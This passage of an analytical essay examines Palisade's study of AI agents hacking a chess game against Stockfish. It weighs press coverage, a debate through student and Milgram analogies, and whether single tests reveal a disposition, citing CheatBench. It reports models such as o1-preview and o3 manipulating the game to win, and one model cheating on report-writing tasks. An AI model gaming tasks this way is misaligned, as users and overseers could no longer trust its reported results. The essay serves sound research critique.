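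BNT makes a bigger addition at the start, where it credits Palisade with proving that AI models are beating top chess players. The study pitted its agents only against an engine they couldn't beat honestly, not against people. The item then says the researchers think models treat rules as guidelines and not as moral law. Palisade may well think so, but you can't tell how a model regards rules by counting hacking attempts.

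The omissions matter more for the trust claim. Without the names and rates, viewers can't learn that most of the models in the February study made no unprompted attempt to hack, or that most of o1-preview's attempts failed. They also need to know the instruction to consider the critics' explanation.

### The student called Steve

One defender of the word "hacking" imagined a teacher who sets a test with a similar trick solution. Students may use the trick, but the defender argued that the teacher would still call it the hacking solution and would rightly be wary of students who used it, because they're the sort who will cause trouble elsewhere.

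The critic answered with a story about one of these students, Steve, who finds the trick. The teacher then writes an article for the public, calling Steve a hacker dozens of times and presenting the test as evidence that he may not be "on track to alignment or safety", a phrase the critic attributed to Palisade's study. Predictably, headlines about Steve the cheat follow. The critic thought this teacher did not care about the truth, had not treated Steve fairly and had not improved public understanding, and accused the teacher of wanting those headlines all along.

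The critic and the defender were imagining different tests. In the critic's version, Steve couldn't beat Stockfish however hard he thought, so he could win only by the trick, and being wary of the winners just means being wary of intelligent students. The defender later explained that the original example assumed a student could in theory win by thinking hard enough, which would make using the trick more of a choice. Palisade's games were much closer to the critic's version.

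Another defender replied that the story left out Steve's history, meaning o1-preview's earlier break-in during a cybersecurity exercise. The teacher set the new test to see whether he would do something similar elsewhere. This defender disliked some of the reporting but thought people had correctly learned that some models will hack things to solve problems.

The defender said people commonly make two mistakes about AI. They think it can't really reason, or they think it is more like a person than it is. A headline about a cheating AI corrects the first mistake but encourages the second. BNT, for instance, reports that the models are acquiring unsportsmanlike human qualities. The defender wished journalists had explained that Steve has few long-term aims and that nobody can call him good or bad in the way they might a person. The defender cared most about what Steve would become.

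That drops the blame claim and turns the trust claim into a forecast about later models. A forecast needs a trend, and the trend in Palisade's results is erratic, since the rate for OpenAI's models fell to zero before rising again. The defender also took the lack of cheating by Claude models as evidence that companies can partly control how their models turn out.

The critic's side had a good answer to the argument that the public learned something true. Believing that models hack things doesn't justify publishing an experiment as evidence that they do. The experiment has to rule out other explanations, and the obvious one here was that the agents took the task for a puzzle. In a separate discussion, a member of Palisade's team accepted a similar standard, saying that researchers who already believe cigarettes cause cancer may hope to show it, but would still be wrong to publish that correct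 conclusion from a bad method.

The charge about headlines is only partly fair. Someone at Palisade wrote that it wants some of its results to make important points clear to non-experts, even when experts could have predicted them. Palisade also gave TIME the story first, and according to López the article came out before the study, so the earliest readers saw the word "cheat" before they could check the prompt. Palisade evidently wanted public attention and could have foreseen the headlines, but that doesn't show it wanted people to misunderstand the result.

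Fairness to Steve is harder to apply to a model, because a real student has a reputation to lose and it is unclear whether a model has anything comparable. The complaint on behalf of readers doesn't depend on whether it does.

### Milgram's volunteers

The defender who invented the teacher also compared the chess games to Milgram's obedience experiments, and asked whether to describe the volunteers as merely following instructions or as guilty of something like attempted manslaughter. The defender thought reasonable people could disagree about that and still take the results seriously.

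In the best-known version of Milgram's experiment, 26 of 40 volunteers went on to the highest voltage, and that number is informative whether or not anybody blames them. When the experimenter gave his orders by telephone instead of in the room, only about a fifth went that far. Most people therefore take the experiments as evidence of what pressure does to ordinary people, not as evidence that those 26 were unusually cruel. If the chess games are like that, a high hacking rate reflects Palisade's setup at least as much as the model, which is the critic's view. But pressure can't explain why models given the same prompt differed so widely.

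A test can examine people's morals while they think it is about something else, as when Milgram told his volunteers that he was studying memory and learning. The defender thought the purpose of such a test depends on its setting. In a side room at DEF CON, a hackers' convention, people are plainly supposed to hack, but elsewhere the same challenge may be a test of morals. The defender thought that whether an act was cheating depended only on what typical participants, organisers and bystanders would think of it.

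But Milgram's volunteers could hear the supposed victim protest, so they could see that something was wrong without knowing the purpose of the experiment. A test of cleverness can also test morals if the person taking it can see that the clever answer wrongs somebody. In Palisade's games, an agent could have wronged only the user, and apart from the fact that the game was chess, the prompt gave no reason to think the user would mind.

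### From one act to a disposition

The trust claim attributes a disposition to the model, meaning a tendency to behave a certain way in certain circumstances. Some dispositions are easy to establish. One broken wine glass is good evidence that others of the same make are fragile. Honesty is harder to establish, because people are honest in some settings and not in others.

In the 1920s the American researchers Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May gave thousands of schoolchildren chances to cheat, lie and steal in classwork, games and other settings. The average correlation between any two of the tests was about 0.23, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. A child who copied answers in class was only a little more likely than others to cheat in a party game. Averaging over more tests helps. If any two tests correlate at r, the average of k tests should correlate with the average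 of k similar ones at

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r).

With r = 0.23, the reliability of one test is 0.23, and that of nine tests together is 0.73. Nine tests would therefore give a fair idea of a child's general honesty, and one would give very little.

Nobody knows the corresponding value for language models, but CheatBench allows a rough estimate. Across the nine agents discussed earlier, cheating in chess and Go correlates at about 0.58 with average cheating over all ten kinds of task, including the board games. If the board games count as one kind in ten, leaving them out lowers the correlation to about 0.44, which could easily be due to chance with only nine agents.

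The same model can behave very differently on different kinds of task. Infobae reports that Claude Fable 5.1 cheated in 5% of some game tasks and 100% of knowledge work, such as writing reports. (Phan and colleagues' own figure for chess and Go is 2%.) A tester who saw only the games would have called Fable honest. Chess results are therefore a poor basis for clearing or condemning a model, and the good behaviour of Claude models at chess is weak evidence of how they write reports.

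Repeating one task supports only a narrow claim, such as that o3 had a strong disposition to hack Palisade's game under Palisade's prompts. Supporting a claim about difficult problems in general requires tasks that differ in whatever might explain the chess result. Some should be winnable honestly and others not, some should state what the user wants the result for, and the shortcuts should vary in kind. CheatBench does much of this. Supporting Ladish's warning about more capable systems, or TIME's example of the restaurant booking, would also require tasks in which the shortcut leaves someone worse off.

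Honeypots may not be enough for that, since a model could behave differently in tasks that nobody designed to tempt it. Records of ordinary use would be better evidence, but cheating is harder to count in them. AISI, quoted by Help Net Security, considers successful cheating especially dangerous in fields where people can't easily verify success, such as AI safety research, and where mistakes have severe consequences, such as military decision-making. If people can't tell whether the work succeeded, they will also have trouble telling how often a model cheated, so predictions about those fields will depend on evidence from tasks that are easier to check.
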